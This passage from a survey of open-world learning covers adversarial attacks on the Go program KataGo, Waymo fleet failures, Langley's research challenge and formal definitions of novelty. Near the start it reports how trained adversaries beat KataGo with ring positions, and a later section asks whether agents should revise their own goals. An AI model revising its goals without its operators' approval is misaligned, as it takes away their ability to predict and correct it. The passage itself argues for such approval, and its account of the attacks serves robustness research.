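| Training on ring positions | 0% | Up to 92%; 56% against a later version (65,536 positions) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | Up to 90%; 42% (65,536 positions) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 positions) | 78% (65,536 positions) |

The two defences that relied on extra training worked well against the attacks they had trained on, but new adversaries soon found other attacks that succeeded. Most of these were again rings, differing in size or in the stones inside them. People barely notice the differences and find each version about equally easy to counter. The program trained on ring positions also lost to a new attack that led it to give away two stones for no reason.

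The defences did increase the computing power that attacks needed. After the nine rounds, a fresh adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues rule out KataGo's type of network as the cause, because the vision transformer had the same weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against its equal may rarely explore unusual positions.

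The attacks also depend on the defender staying the same. Wang and colleagues assume a fixed defender because developers usually deploy trained models without further learning. A human who lost a large ring of stones in this way would be wary of the next one, but KataGo can lose to the same trick repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the defender keep learning while the adversary does as one remedy, but they did not test it.

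### A power cut across a city

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped around the city. Bloomberg Government reported that several stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (*Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

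Waymo's designers had foreseen dark traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. The delayed answers added to the congestion.

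A rule that works for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose the company can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receives 5, so cars wait only a few seconds. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 20 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour it reaches 300, and a car that asks then will wait another half an hour for an answer. The mistake is the assumption that cars will rarely need help at the same time, not any car's judgement of its own junction.

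According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled taxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Waymo ended the problem by telling the fleet to pull over and park, then bringing the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company had also begun a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts. Most of this account comes from Waymo, which had an interest in how the company looked. The 7,000 crossings are only the successes, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of cars that stalled.

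A similar problem arose in July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the roads for hours. An empty battery is one of the most predictable problems for an electric car, but a car stuck in a jam can't drive to a charger, and a jam traps many cars at once.

Road construction has been a more lasting problem for Waymo and has led to official action. Like the wall that builders moved in the delivery robot's office, a ramp closure shuts a route that was open the day before. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites led to a recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles in June 2026. In November, California's Department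 of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". KTVU, in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), reported that the order followed further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Either the recall did not fix the cause of the earlier incidents, or the later ones had a different cause, which would mean that construction zones vary more than a single repair could cover.

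### Who noticed, and who made the repair

Most of these events were ordinary. People cross roads in the middle of a block, and novices can learn to protect a ring of stones. A situation can be new to an agent even if everyone around it has seen it many times.

The agents differed in whether they detected a problem. The Uber car's software reported no fault, and the Atari agents kept applying policies that no longer worked. Waymo's cars detected that they might need outside confirmation at a dark junction, but they still stopped moving when the answers came late.

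Where a fault was repaired, people did it after the failure. No agent diagnosed its own mistake or changed its own model while it was failing. Investigators and engineers worked out what was wrong with Uber's software, and the company resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash. KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and Waymo's engineers wrote an update.

It is harder to say how common such failures are. The NTSB traced the causes of one crash almost second by second, but one crash can't establish a rate. In the Atari and Go experiments, researchers can repeat the same change many times and measure its effect precisely. However, the Atari researchers chose the changes, and the Go adversaries were trained specifically to find a weakness, so a 97% loss rate against an adversary does not mean that KataGo often loses to ordinary players. The experiments also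 tested agents trained on a single game, so the results may not carry over to language-model agents, whose training is far broader.

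## What did Langley ask for in 2020?

Uber's engineers and KataGo's developer repaired their systems after the systems failed. Langley wanted agents to make such repairs themselves while still operating, and he called such agents "radically autonomous". His 2020 paper defines the task, lists the abilities it requires and proposes ways to run experiments on it.

### A vehicle in unfamiliar water

Langley's main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle designed to work near the surface along a coast. Its expertise is reliable there, but then it enters a region with unfamiliar rocks, kelp that can foul its propellers and predators that may attack it. Visibility is low, sonar echoes are distorted and strong currents could drag it off course. Near a volcanic vent, it encounters upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries. Langley wants the vehicle to recognize that these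 conditions are outside its expertise, and to adapt fast enough to avoid disaster and continue its mission.

He states the general problem in terms of what the agent has and what it must find. The agent has:

- an architecture, meaning the machinery that uses expertise to operate in a range of environments;
- expertise that gives acceptable performance in those environments;
- limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes have made its performance worse.

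It must find when the changes occurred and what revised expertise will make its performance acceptable again.

This wording excludes several easier problems. Nobody tells the agent that something has changed, and it does not have time to collect a large new training set. Its performance must also have dropped. If guards on the propellers happened to keep the kelp out, the vehicle could continue its mission, but it would not have solved Langley's problem. The wording does allow any kind of task, and the original expertise can be handwritten or learned.

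Langley also assumes that the changes are reasonably stable and that the agent can revise its expertise faster than the environment changes. A current that lasts for months is worth learning about, but a moment of turbulence needs only a rudder correction. If the agent learns too slowly, each revision will be out of date before it is useful.

The other assumption is that changes are piecemeal, so most of the agent's expertise stays correct. Langley treats learning as a search through possible models, and this assumption makes the search much smaller. Suppose the vehicle's model contains 40 yes-or-no assumptions, such as whether kelp can stop a propeller. A learner starting from nothing has 2⁴⁰ possible models to choose from, or about 1.1 trillion. If the old model is wrong about only one or two of the assumptions, the number of possible revisions is

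40 + (40 × 39) / 2 = 820.

Relearning everything would therefore waste time, and the agent would have to do it again after every later change.

The more of the old model is wrong, the less it helps to assume that changes are piecemeal. If exactly ten of the 40 assumptions were wrong, there would be about 850 million possible revisions. Langley's example comes close to this difficulty, because the vehicle meets new rocks, plants, animals and currents on the same trip. Assuming piecemeal change is a weaker form of the closed-world assumption, because the agent no longer treats its whole model as correct but still relies on most of it.

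### Following one fault to its repair

Langley divides the work among four components: performance, monitoring, diagnosis and repair. One of his examples of a fault is a vehicle that veers to the right, and he mentions a cross current and a misaligned propeller as possible causes. The numbers below show how an agent might tell these two causes apart.

The performance component perceives, reasons, plans and controls the agent's movements in pursuit of its goals. If it sends the vehicle north at 2 metres per second, using a compass to keep it pointing north, the model predicts that the vehicle will be 20 metres further north after 10 seconds.

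The monitoring component compares such expectations with observations. After 10 seconds the vehicle is 20 metres further north but 3 metres to the east. If its position readings are normally accurate to about half a metre, measurement error is unlikely to explain the eastward shift. Langley wants this component to monitor the environment too, so that it would detect unreliable sonar.

The diagnostic component looks for the part of the expertise that is wrong, proposes causes and chooses among them. For a vehicle heading north, a current could be pushing it east at 0.3 metres per second, or a misaligned propeller could be pushing it to its own right at the same speed. Both explain the observation. If the vehicle turns round and heads south, a current will still push it east, but a misaligned propeller will push it west, which is now to its right.

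The repair component then changes the faulty part. If the cause is a current, the vehicle adds the current to its model of motion and steers to the left of north by

arcsin(0.3 / 2) ≈ 8.6°.

If the cause is the propeller, it needs a new model of the propeller instead.

An agent can regain its performance for a while with the wrong explanation. Suppose the vehicle skipped the diagnosis and blamed the propeller when a current was the cause. It would learn to steer about 8.6° to the left of its target, which would work on the way north. On the way home, left is east, so the correction would add to the current and the vehicle would drift about 6 metres every 10 seconds, instead of the 3 it would drift without any correction.

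These components need an architecture that specifies how they interact. In this example, it has to specify how the agent decides whether to interrupt the mission for a test turn. Langley claimed in 2020 that researchers had studied each ability separately but had not combined them in one system.

### Why existing methods were not enough

Langley accepts that reinforcement learning, which needs no handwritten model, could in principle handle open worlds, but objects that it needs millions of repeated runs. If each run took the vehicle ten minutes, a million runs would take 19 years. Game-playing programs avoid this delay by practising in fast simulations. The vehicle can't do the same after an unexpected change, because simulating the new conditions accurately would require the knowledge it lacks.

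The objection applies to learning by trial and error after the change. It does not rule out training an agent beforehand in thousands of different simulated seas, in the hope that it will adapt quickly to a new one.

Langley then lists eight lines of research that could contribute:

- Model-based diagnosis and repair finds faults in a system by reasoning from a model of how it should work.
- Integrated planning, execution and monitoring lets an agent check whether its plan is working as it carries it out.
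- Metacognition examines records of the agent's own reasoning to find wrong or missing knowledge.
- Problem reformulation changes how an agent represents situations and actions to make a task easier.
- Change detection looks for shifts in a stream of data.
- Theory revision uses training cases to improve the predictions of an existing model.
- Scientific discovery systems find laws and models that explain observations.
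- Transfer learning applies expertise from one situation to another.

Langley argues that none of these eight approaches is enough alone, though he names a specific shortcoming for only three. Model-based diagnosis focuses on particular cases rather than general models, so it might find that this vehicle's battery is failing without learning that vents damage batteries. Change detection usually deals with classification, and transfer learning requires someone to tell the system that a change has occurred. Readers have to infer the shortcomings of the other five from his short descriptions. Theory revision, for example, could supply the repair component, but something else would have to notice the problem and keep the vehicle running. Holder and colleagues, including Langley, repeated the list and the conclusion in 2025.

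### Describing a world and the ways it can change

To study change systematically, researchers need a way to describe what is changing. Langley proposes describing an environment in four parts and treats each kind of change as an operation on one of them. This description is separate from the agent's own model, which may be wrong or use different concepts.

| Part | What it covers | Examples of changes |
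|---|---|---|
| Space and time | The extent of the setting, and "fields" whose values vary by place and time, such as salinity | A larger area; a reversed current; viscosity that starts to vary with location |
| Structures | Objects and their categories; the beliefs and knowledge in agents' memories | A new species or type of vehicle; a different belief about who is an ally |
| Processes | Physical events, the effects of actions, and perception | Hail storms; a new jumping action; a slower turning speed; blind spots |
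| Constraints | Physical laws; agents' goals, values and social norms | New temperature limits for a chemical reaction; new rules in a race |

The two explanations for the veering vehicle belong in different rows. A current is a field in space and time, while a misaligned propeller changes a process, here what happens when the vehicle acts. The rehung door in the delivery robot's office also changes a process. The gap in Uber's software concerns a constraint, because crossing at a crosswalk is a social norm. Langley calls norms "soft" constraints, since people can ignore them when something else matters more.

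A change in one part can affect another. For example, Langley notes that changing the density of objects, a structural change, may alter what happens when an agent tries to move them. His description is informal, and he acknowledges that a full theory would need a formal language for stating such changes.

### The novelty response curve

Langley recommends running experiments in detailed simulators because researchers have few opportunities to introduce surprises into the real world. The simulator should read object types, fields and processes from a file, so that a researcher can create a new world by editing the file.

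He then proposes plotting the agent's performance over time and marking each moment when the researcher changes the environment. He calls this plot a novelty response curve. Suppose the vehicle normally collects 20 samples per dive. A current appears before dive 6, and the number drops to 5, then climbs back to 20 over several dives. Before dive 15, a change in the water distorts the sonar, and the number drops and recovers again. The plot has a scalloped shape, with one dip for each change.

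Langley suggests averaging over tens of trials because a single run may be unusual. But the changes should come at random times so that the agent cannot anticipate them, and this makes a simple average misleading. Suppose the current appears before dive 6 in one run and before dive 9 in another. In each run, the vehicle collects 5 samples on the next dive instead of the usual 20, then recovers fully on the following dive. The average shows two mild dips to 12.5 samples, although each vehicle had one severe dip.

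Researchers could stretch or shrink the curves until the changes line up, but they would lose information about how fast the agent adapted. Langley therefore suggests also measuring how long the agent takes to detect each change and how fast its performance improves after that. If a vehicle takes 11 dives to recover from a change, its designers should work on monitoring if it took eight of those dives to detect the change, but on diagnosis and repair if it took only one.

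### Two hypotheses to test

Langley would rather find out which kinds of change are hardest, and why, than ask only whether one system beats another, which he considers uninformative. He offers two hypotheses as examples. One is that agents will recover more easily from changes in what his framework calls structures (categories and attributes) than from changes in processes (interactions and capabilities).

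This seems plausible, since a new species of fish doesn't affect the vehicle's steering, while a damaged rudder affects every turn. But the size of the change also matters. A new species of kelp that jams the propellers is a change in structure, and a 2% reduction in turning speed is a change in a process, yet the kelp is clearly worse. A fair test would need changes of similar difficulty. Otherwise, agents might recover slowly from changes in processes because the experimenters had chosen larger ones. However, Holder and colleagues report that researchers have found no clear set of variables that determines a task's difficulty. The difficulty also depends on the agent.

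The other hypothesis is that global changes will hurt performance more than local ones, but that agents will recover from global changes faster. If the whole ocean becomes more viscous, every movement goes slightly wrong and provides evidence about the cause. Suppose the vehicle needs 30 observations to identify the change. If it makes 100 movements an hour, it will have enough evidence of a global change in 18 minutes. If the change affects only one channel that the vehicle enters twice an hour, it will need 15 hours.

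The prediction about recovery therefore depends on how quickly the agent gathers evidence. It could be wrong if a global change also damages the agent's ability to observe, for example by distorting sonar everywhere, or if the agent cannot survive the change long enough to learn from it.

### Earlier calls and the debt to DARPA

Two presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had already addressed the problem. Eric Horvitz titled his 2008 presidential address "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World". According to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's summary in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), Horvitz said that the open world is complex and that dealing with it requires combining sensing, learning and reasoning.

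In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the published version of his 2016 presidential address, Dietterich divides the history of AI into three periods. Until about 1984, researchers worked mainly on "known knowns", such as chess and planning in fully observed worlds. From about 1980 they also worked on "known unknowns", such as which of several listed diseases a patient has. Dietterich thought a third period had begun, in which AI would have to cope with "unknown unknowns", meaning aspects of the world that its models leave out.

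He gives two reasons why designers can't avoid these by building a complete model. They can't list every precondition and consequence of an action. And even if they could, a more complex model needs more data. Dietterich summarizes the theory of machine learning roughly as

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size,

so a model ten times as complex needs about ten times as much data for the same error rate.

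Dietterich had encountered the problem in his own work. His group trained a program to recognize 54 groups of stream insects, but real samples also contained leaves, twigs and other species, and the program assigned each of these to one of the 54 groups. The researchers tried rejecting low-confidence classifications. With the confidence threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the program wrongly rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects.

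Dietterich discusses four remedies for unmodelled aspects of the world: detecting that a model has failed, using models of cause and effect, combining several methods, and giving systems larger models. These might help an agent notice that its knowledge is inadequate or survive a mistake. Langley also wanted the agent to work out which part of its expertise was wrong and change it.

Langley cites neither address, but he acknowledges a large debt to Ted Senator, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In February 2019, DARPA (2019) announced Senator's programme, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Senator illustrated the problem by asking people to imagine that "the rules for chess were changed mid-game". According to TechWell's *Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Dynamic Environments* (2019), he said an AI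 system would have to recognize that the world has changed, characterize how it changed, adapt its response and update its model.

These steps resemble Langley's components, but Senator separates adapting the response from updating the model. The difference matters in an emergency, such as when a vehicle's batteries are failing near a vent and it should leave before working out the chemistry. In Langley's scheme, better performance comes from repaired expertise, so a quick escape would have to rely on the performance component's existing knowledge.

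Much of the rest of Langley's paper also has a counterpart in DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019). DARPA defined novelty as a violation of explicit or implicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. It asked for separate measures of how well a system identifies a change and how well it responds. It also raised the distinction between local and global novelty, and suggested methods including fault diagnosis, problem reformulation and theory revision. Langley's main additions were the statement of what the agent has and what it must find, the four-part description of environments, and the novelty response curve. He also concentrated on physical agents, whereas DARPA's examples included card games and image classifiers.

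### Learning still needs assumptions

In his 2022 sequel, Langley responds to researchers who had misread "open-world learning" as requiring a learner free of constraints, which he calls unrealistic. Any learner needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that limit which models it considers or the order in which it tries them. If a vehicle drifts east for ten seconds, for example, countless models fit that observation, including one in which it drifts only on certain days. A stronger bias reduces the number of observations needed, which matters in open-world learning because the learner has few.

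The agent gets some of this bias from its existing expertise, because it can look for small revisions to that expertise. Langley thinks it needs more bias than this. He first considers cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which are general designs for a mind that specify its memories and how it uses them. He concludes that they are too general to help much, because most of them specify little about what the memories contain.

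Langley proposes "content-laden" architectures for agents in physical environments. Their long-term knowledge would consist of concepts, maps, skills and processes. For the underwater vehicle, the concepts would include kelp, the map would show the vent, the skills would describe what the rudder does, and the processes would include how currents move things. When something unexpected happened, the vehicle would look for an explanation involving one of these kinds of knowledge. The delivery robot could represent its new lift as a concept, a link on its map and a skill for pressing the button.

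Such an agent would still assume that these kinds of knowledge are sufficient. This is a much weaker assumption than assuming that its list of objects and actions is complete, but it can also be wrong. If the office introduced a rule that robots must give way to visitors, the delivery robot would have no obvious place to store it. The rule concerns what the robot should do, which Langley treats separately from knowledge of objects, places and what the robot can do.

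### Should an agent revise its own goals?

Langley uses "motives" to mean general knowledge about how much an agent values particular situations and activities. In the 2022 paper he argues that a full theory of open-world learning must explain how agents revise their motives as well as their models. His example is an Olympic runner with a badly injured knee who can no longer hope to win races. The runner may instead learn to value golf or mentoring young athletes. A drone with damaged rotors may be unable to achieve some of its mission's objectives, and Langley asks whether it should then change what it values.

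Most drone operators would want their drone's goals to stay fixed, because they chose those goals and rely on them to predict what it will do. The damaged drone also doesn't need new values to behave sensibly. Suppose its operators give it 10 points for photographing a distant site and 4 for a nearby one. With working rotors it can reach either three distant sites or six nearby ones, so it chooses the distant sites, for 30 points instead of 24. After the damage it can reach no distant sites but can still reach five nearby ones, so the same values lead it to choose those, for 20 points.

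Similarly, the runner might have valued sport and achievement all along and taken up golf because running no longer provided them. The example supports Langley's claim only if the runner comes to value something for new reasons.

A better argument for revising motives is that an agent's goals depend on its concepts. Suppose the underwater vehicle has instructions to collect three kinds of rock, each with an assigned value, and it finds a fourth kind near the vent. Once it has learned the new concept, someone or something has to decide how much that rock is worth. Langley suggests that an agent could carry over values from similar things or imitate the motives of other agents. It could also report the discovery and let its operators decide, which would keep them in control but might be impossible on a long mission without communication.

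Goals can also be wrong from the start. Dietterich gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. A car that took this literally could break laws, injure pedestrians or even kill its occupants. Keeping that goal fixed would be dangerous, but that does not mean the car should choose a replacement by itself.

Langley recognizes that revising motives makes evaluation difficult. An agent that sets its own criteria for success cannot be judged by an outside measure, and it might assign a high value to everything. This also weakens his original problem statement, because an agent that must restore "acceptable performance" but may change what counts as acceptable can succeed by lowering its standards.

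He suggests requiring motives to change gradually. But small changes can add up to a large one. If an agent may reduce the value it places on people's safety by 1% at a time, 100 reductions leave

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the original value. Langley himself writes that gradual change might be enough only if the environment changes slowly, whereas he defines open-world learning by sudden changes. A limit on the total change, or a rule that operators must approve each revision, would address the danger more directly. An agent could still revise its plans and expectations freely under such a rule.

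### Liu's complaint

Langley's 2020 paper describes no working agent. Its abstract gives the aim as to "pose a new research challenge" and outline how to study it, and AAAI published the paper in a track for "Blue Sky" papers. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the guest-greeting hotel robot, complain that it presents "blue-sky ideas" without sufficient detail or an implemented system. But a paper that argues that nobody has yet built a certain kind of system does not need to include one. Langley used the same format in *Agents of exploration and discovery*, where he challenges researchers to build agents that explore new environments and describe them in scientific terms.

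The complaint about detail is stronger, because researchers should be able to tell when they have met a challenge. Langley does not say how much experience counts as "limited" or how much performance counts as "acceptable". A vehicle that recovered after a week of data collection might pass or fail, depending on the judge. No single number would suit every agent, but researchers could set one for each task. DARPA's call, published eight months before Langley's paper, included example metrics with targets. Langley accepts part of this point when he says that researchers cannot test his hypotheses until they specify explicit tasks.

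Liu and colleagues offer their own framework, SOLA, in which an agent detects something new, works out how to respond and learns from it without an engineer's help. They also describe a dialogue system that implements it. SOLA is more concrete than Langley's framework but differs in scope, since it sets aside several forms of data shift, including concept drift, in which the right answers for familiar inputs change. It also relies heavily on interaction for training data, as when the hotel robot asks a new guest's name. The underwater vehicle could not ask anyone whether a current or its propeller was pushing it off course, so it would have to experiment.

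## What counts as a novelty?

DARPA defines novelty as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) consider this a good definition but a very broad one, and their examples from Monopoly show why the breadth is a problem. Monopoly players may build on a property only when they own every property of its colour. The two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, are both blue. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, a colour no other property has, its owner can build on it at once. Turning both lime green also violates an assumption about colours, but nobody needs to play differently.

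### Dissimilarity and regret

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty relative to an agent, its task and its past experience. The lift that replaced the delivery robot's corridor door would not be new to a robot that had worked in a building with lifts. The sculpture in the corridor makes no difference to deliveries, but it would matter to a robot that kept an inventory of the building's art.

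The framework measures dissimilarity, which is how far a situation differs from anything the agent has met before, and regret, which is how much performance the agent loses by choosing the wrong action. Researchers can apply both measures to the world or to what the agent observes of it. If w is the full state of the world, the agent receives only P(w), the part its sensors detect.

A new state w′ is a world novelty if

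min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w,

where D_w is the dissimilarity, the minimum is over every state w that the agent has experienced, and δ_w is a threshold that suits the task. In other words, even the most similar past state is too different. An observation novelty meets the same condition with D_o, which compares states only by what the sensors report about them. "Experience" here means everything the agent has been through, whether or not it stored a memory of it.

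The agent may also misjudge what is new. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, describe a simulated fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. When the missiles' range increases, the AI agent in control doesn't recognize the change and keeps sending aircraft, which are shot down. In the framework, this is an ignored novelty.

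In a faux novelty, the agent detects a change that has not happened. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) give a fitting example in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*. Developers built an underwater vehicle's software in a simulator where every change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the vehicle's situation. In the sea, noise produces many different readings of effectively the same situation. Such software keeps reporting discrepancies and replanning, and the vehicle can freeze or drift off course. The developers had to simplify the sensor data before it reached the planner.

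Regret compares the agent's action a with the best available action a*:

R = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*),

where ℓ is the loss that follows from an action. World regret, R_w, takes as its standard an oracle that knows the full state of the world. Observation regret, R_o, can take the best agent that has only the same sensor readings. Boult and colleagues use regret to define two further kinds of novelty:

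- A managed novelty is a world novelty that causes almost no regret, so R < ε for some small threshold ε.
- A nuisance novelty is one where the two regrets clearly disagree, for example because R_w > ε_w but R_o ≤ ε_o.

Other researchers have used "nuisance" more loosely. Chadwick and colleagues suggest that a missile with a range of 51 km instead of the expected 50 might be a nuisance novelty, because it probably wouldn't affect the agent. By the definitions above, a change that doesn't affect the agent's performance counts as "managed". *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) applies the framework to programs that identify what people are doing in videos, and uses "nuisance" for unfamiliar camera angles, colour shifts, blur and noise.

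### A stronger push and a hidden wind

Boult and colleagues try out their definitions on CartPole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart runs off its track. It observes the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. It doesn't observe gravity, the masses, the strength of its push or any other force on the cart. Before each push, it simulates both options using assumed values for these quantities and picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright.

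To measure the dissimilarity between an old world and a new one, the researchers start both from the same observed state, apply the same push and take the squared difference between the resulting observations. Suppose the push becomes stronger, from 10 units to 12. The cart and pole together have a mass of 1.1 units and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. Ignoring the pole's pull on the cart, the agent expects a push to change the cart's velocity by

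10 × 0.02 / 1.1 ≈ 0.18,

but the velocity changes by about 0.22. This error recurs with every push, so an agent that checked its predictions could detect the change. Yet the change is harmless. The agent only has to choose between left and right, and a wrong estimate of the push's strength rarely alters which is better. In the experiments, reasonable changes to the push or to gravity did not hurt an agent that never updated its model. The regret is zero, and the novelty is managed.

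Now suppose the push has its usual strength, but a steady force of 6 units, like a wind, drives the cart to the right. The agent cannot observe the wind and assumes there is none. A push to the right now has the effect of 16 units and a push to the left only 4, so an agent that relies on its simulation will push left too rarely. If the agent pushes right and the pole falls, but a push to the left would have kept the pole up, then ℓ(w, a) = 1 and ℓ(w, a*) = 0, so the regret is 1. In the experiments, performance fell further as the gap between the real force and the assumed one grew.

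The wind is hidden, but it makes the agent's predictions wrong, so the agent could estimate the force from its errors and adapt. Adapting would be much harder with an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. An oracle would see the pendulum coming and move the cart, while the best agent with only the four numbers might have no warning. World regret would be high and observation regret low, which makes the pendulum a nuisance novelty. Penalizing agents for failing to dodge it would measure their sensors. Boult and colleagues advise experimenters to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them in the scoring.

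Regret can also mislead when a change is too severe for any agent to handle. If the wind is stronger than 10 units, a push to the left cannot hold the cart against it, and the pole falls whatever the agent does. The best action then loses as much as the agent's action, so the regret is zero and the formula classifies the change as a managed novelty. Experimenters therefore need to report performance as well as regret.

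### Changes in behaviour and changes in circumstances

A definition based on experience makes agents hard to compare. If one delivery robot has worked with lifts and another has not, the same lift is a novelty for only one of them. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, instead define a novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. Researchers can then give both robots the same novelty, although the robot that does better may do so because it has used a lift before.

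Molineaux and colleagues divide an environment into two parts. The domain specifies which kinds of things exist, what actions do and what happens without anyone acting. The scenario generator draws the starting situations at random and specifies how to score performance. An R-transformation changes the domain, and a T-transformation changes the scenario generator. The letters come from a theory of creativity in which R stands for the rules that define a space of possibilities and T stands for the rules for moving through it.

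One of their R-transformations gives CartPole agents a budget and subtracts the force of each push from it. If a push also requires enough remaining budget, an agent that corrects every slight tilt will run out.

Their example of a scenario generator is Mudworld, where rovers travel across a grid of 36 cells. Each cell has a 30% chance of being muddy, and mud roughly halves a rover's speed. Raising the chance of mud to 60% would be a T-transformation. If a dry cell takes one minute and a muddy cell two, a direct trip across four cells takes an average of

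4 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) = 5.2 minutes

before the change and

4 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) = 6.4 minutes

after it. Mud has the same effect as before, so the rover's operators are still correct, but a schedule based on the old average will be too tight. In the delivery robot's office, rehanging a door is an R-transformation, while moving deliveries to the night is a T-transformation.

The distinction matters for repair because an R-transformation makes part of the agent's account of how the world behaves wrong, whereas a T-transformation may leave that account correct, and the agent may only need to revise what it expects to encounter. But whether a change is an R- or a T-transformation depends on how the environment is described. Mudworld's generator draws a new value for the rovers' speed in mud for each scenario, so slowing them further would be a T-transformation, although most people would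 call it a change in how mud behaves.

### The eight types in SAIL-ON

Researchers in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme sorted novelties by the part of the environment that changes. Holder and colleagues give the final version of this classification, with a chess example for each type.

| Group | Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without goals | The board has more columns |
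| | Agents | Things with goals | The opponent has a new opening strategy |
| | Actions | Other agents' behaviour | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing a piece costs the agent one of its own |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements that don't depend on a specific entity | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
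| | Goals | Other agents' objectives | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| | Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

SAIL-ON called this list a hierarchy, but the later types are not necessarily harder for an agent to handle. *NovPhy* (2023) uses the list to design novelties for a test of physical reasoning, and says it helps testers cover a wide range of changes and find which kinds an agent fails on.

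The types overlap. A new opening strategy could be a change in the opponent or in the opponent's behaviour. Chadwick and colleagues put each novelty under the type that fits best. Molineaux and colleagues wrote a formal test for each type, which settles some cases. A new kind of object counts as an object novelty only if it can affect what happens or how well an agent scores, so a sculpture that never gets in the way would not count. But a change that gives another agent's action a new effect on the relationship between two objects can pass the tests for both actions and interactions. Molineaux and colleagues also acknowledge that a novelty's type has sometimes changed when people described the same environment differently.

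Langley divided environments into space and time, structures, processes and constraints, and found a place for all nine types on an earlier SAIL-ON list. The final list fits less neatly. New objects are still changes in structure and new goals changes in constraints. However, Langley put the earlier "environment" type under space and time, whereas chess pieces that move forward every three turns look more like a process. He matched "relations" to physical constraints, such as the law that two solid objects cannot occupy the same place, but swapping the rooks and bishops only alters the starting position.

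The largest mismatch concerns the agent's own body. The earlier list had a type for capabilities, which Langley matched to the effects of an agent's actions. In the final list, "actions" covers only what other agents do, so the underwater vehicle's misaligned propeller does not clearly fit any type.

### Other meanings of "open world"

Some researchers use "open world" for a narrower problem than Langley's, and others for a more demanding one. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, concentrate on new classes. They score how far an input is from each class the agent knows and treat the input as novel if the lowest score reaches a threshold. They distinguish novelty from rarity. A chief executive's salary is far from the other salaries in a company, but it isn't novel if the system already knows about it. A novel input may not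 need a new class, since a program that has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens can put its first tiger in that class.

Liu and colleagues use "open-world learning" for a system that detects novel inputs and learns new classes after people label them and engineers start the retraining. They reserve "self-initiated open world learning" for agents that start the process themselves after deployment, as in the later SOLA framework. Langley's "open-world learning" already requires this independence, so a system could meet Liu and colleagues' definition of the term but not Langley's. Liu and colleagues also expect that an agent able to learn new classes could handle other shifts in its data relatively easily. That may be true of a classifier, but it doesn't follow for an agent with a faulty operator.

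In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", meaning it not only withstands adverse events but gets better at handling them, as the immune system does. Suppose the delivery robot fails 20 times before it adapts to the rehung door, then another 20 times before it adapts to a sliding door that staff install later. It may meet Langley's requirements both times. An antifragile robot would fail fewer times with the sliding door, perhaps because it learned from the rehung door to check which way a door moves.

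This example depends on the two doors being different. If the second door also opened outwards, the robot would already have experienced it, so it would not be a novelty in Boult and colleagues' sense. A quick response would show only that the robot had remembered its first repair. The immune system often improves by remembering in this way, and immunity to one virus may give little protection against an unrelated one. The analogy therefore sets too low a standard for an agent that faces a new kind of change each time.

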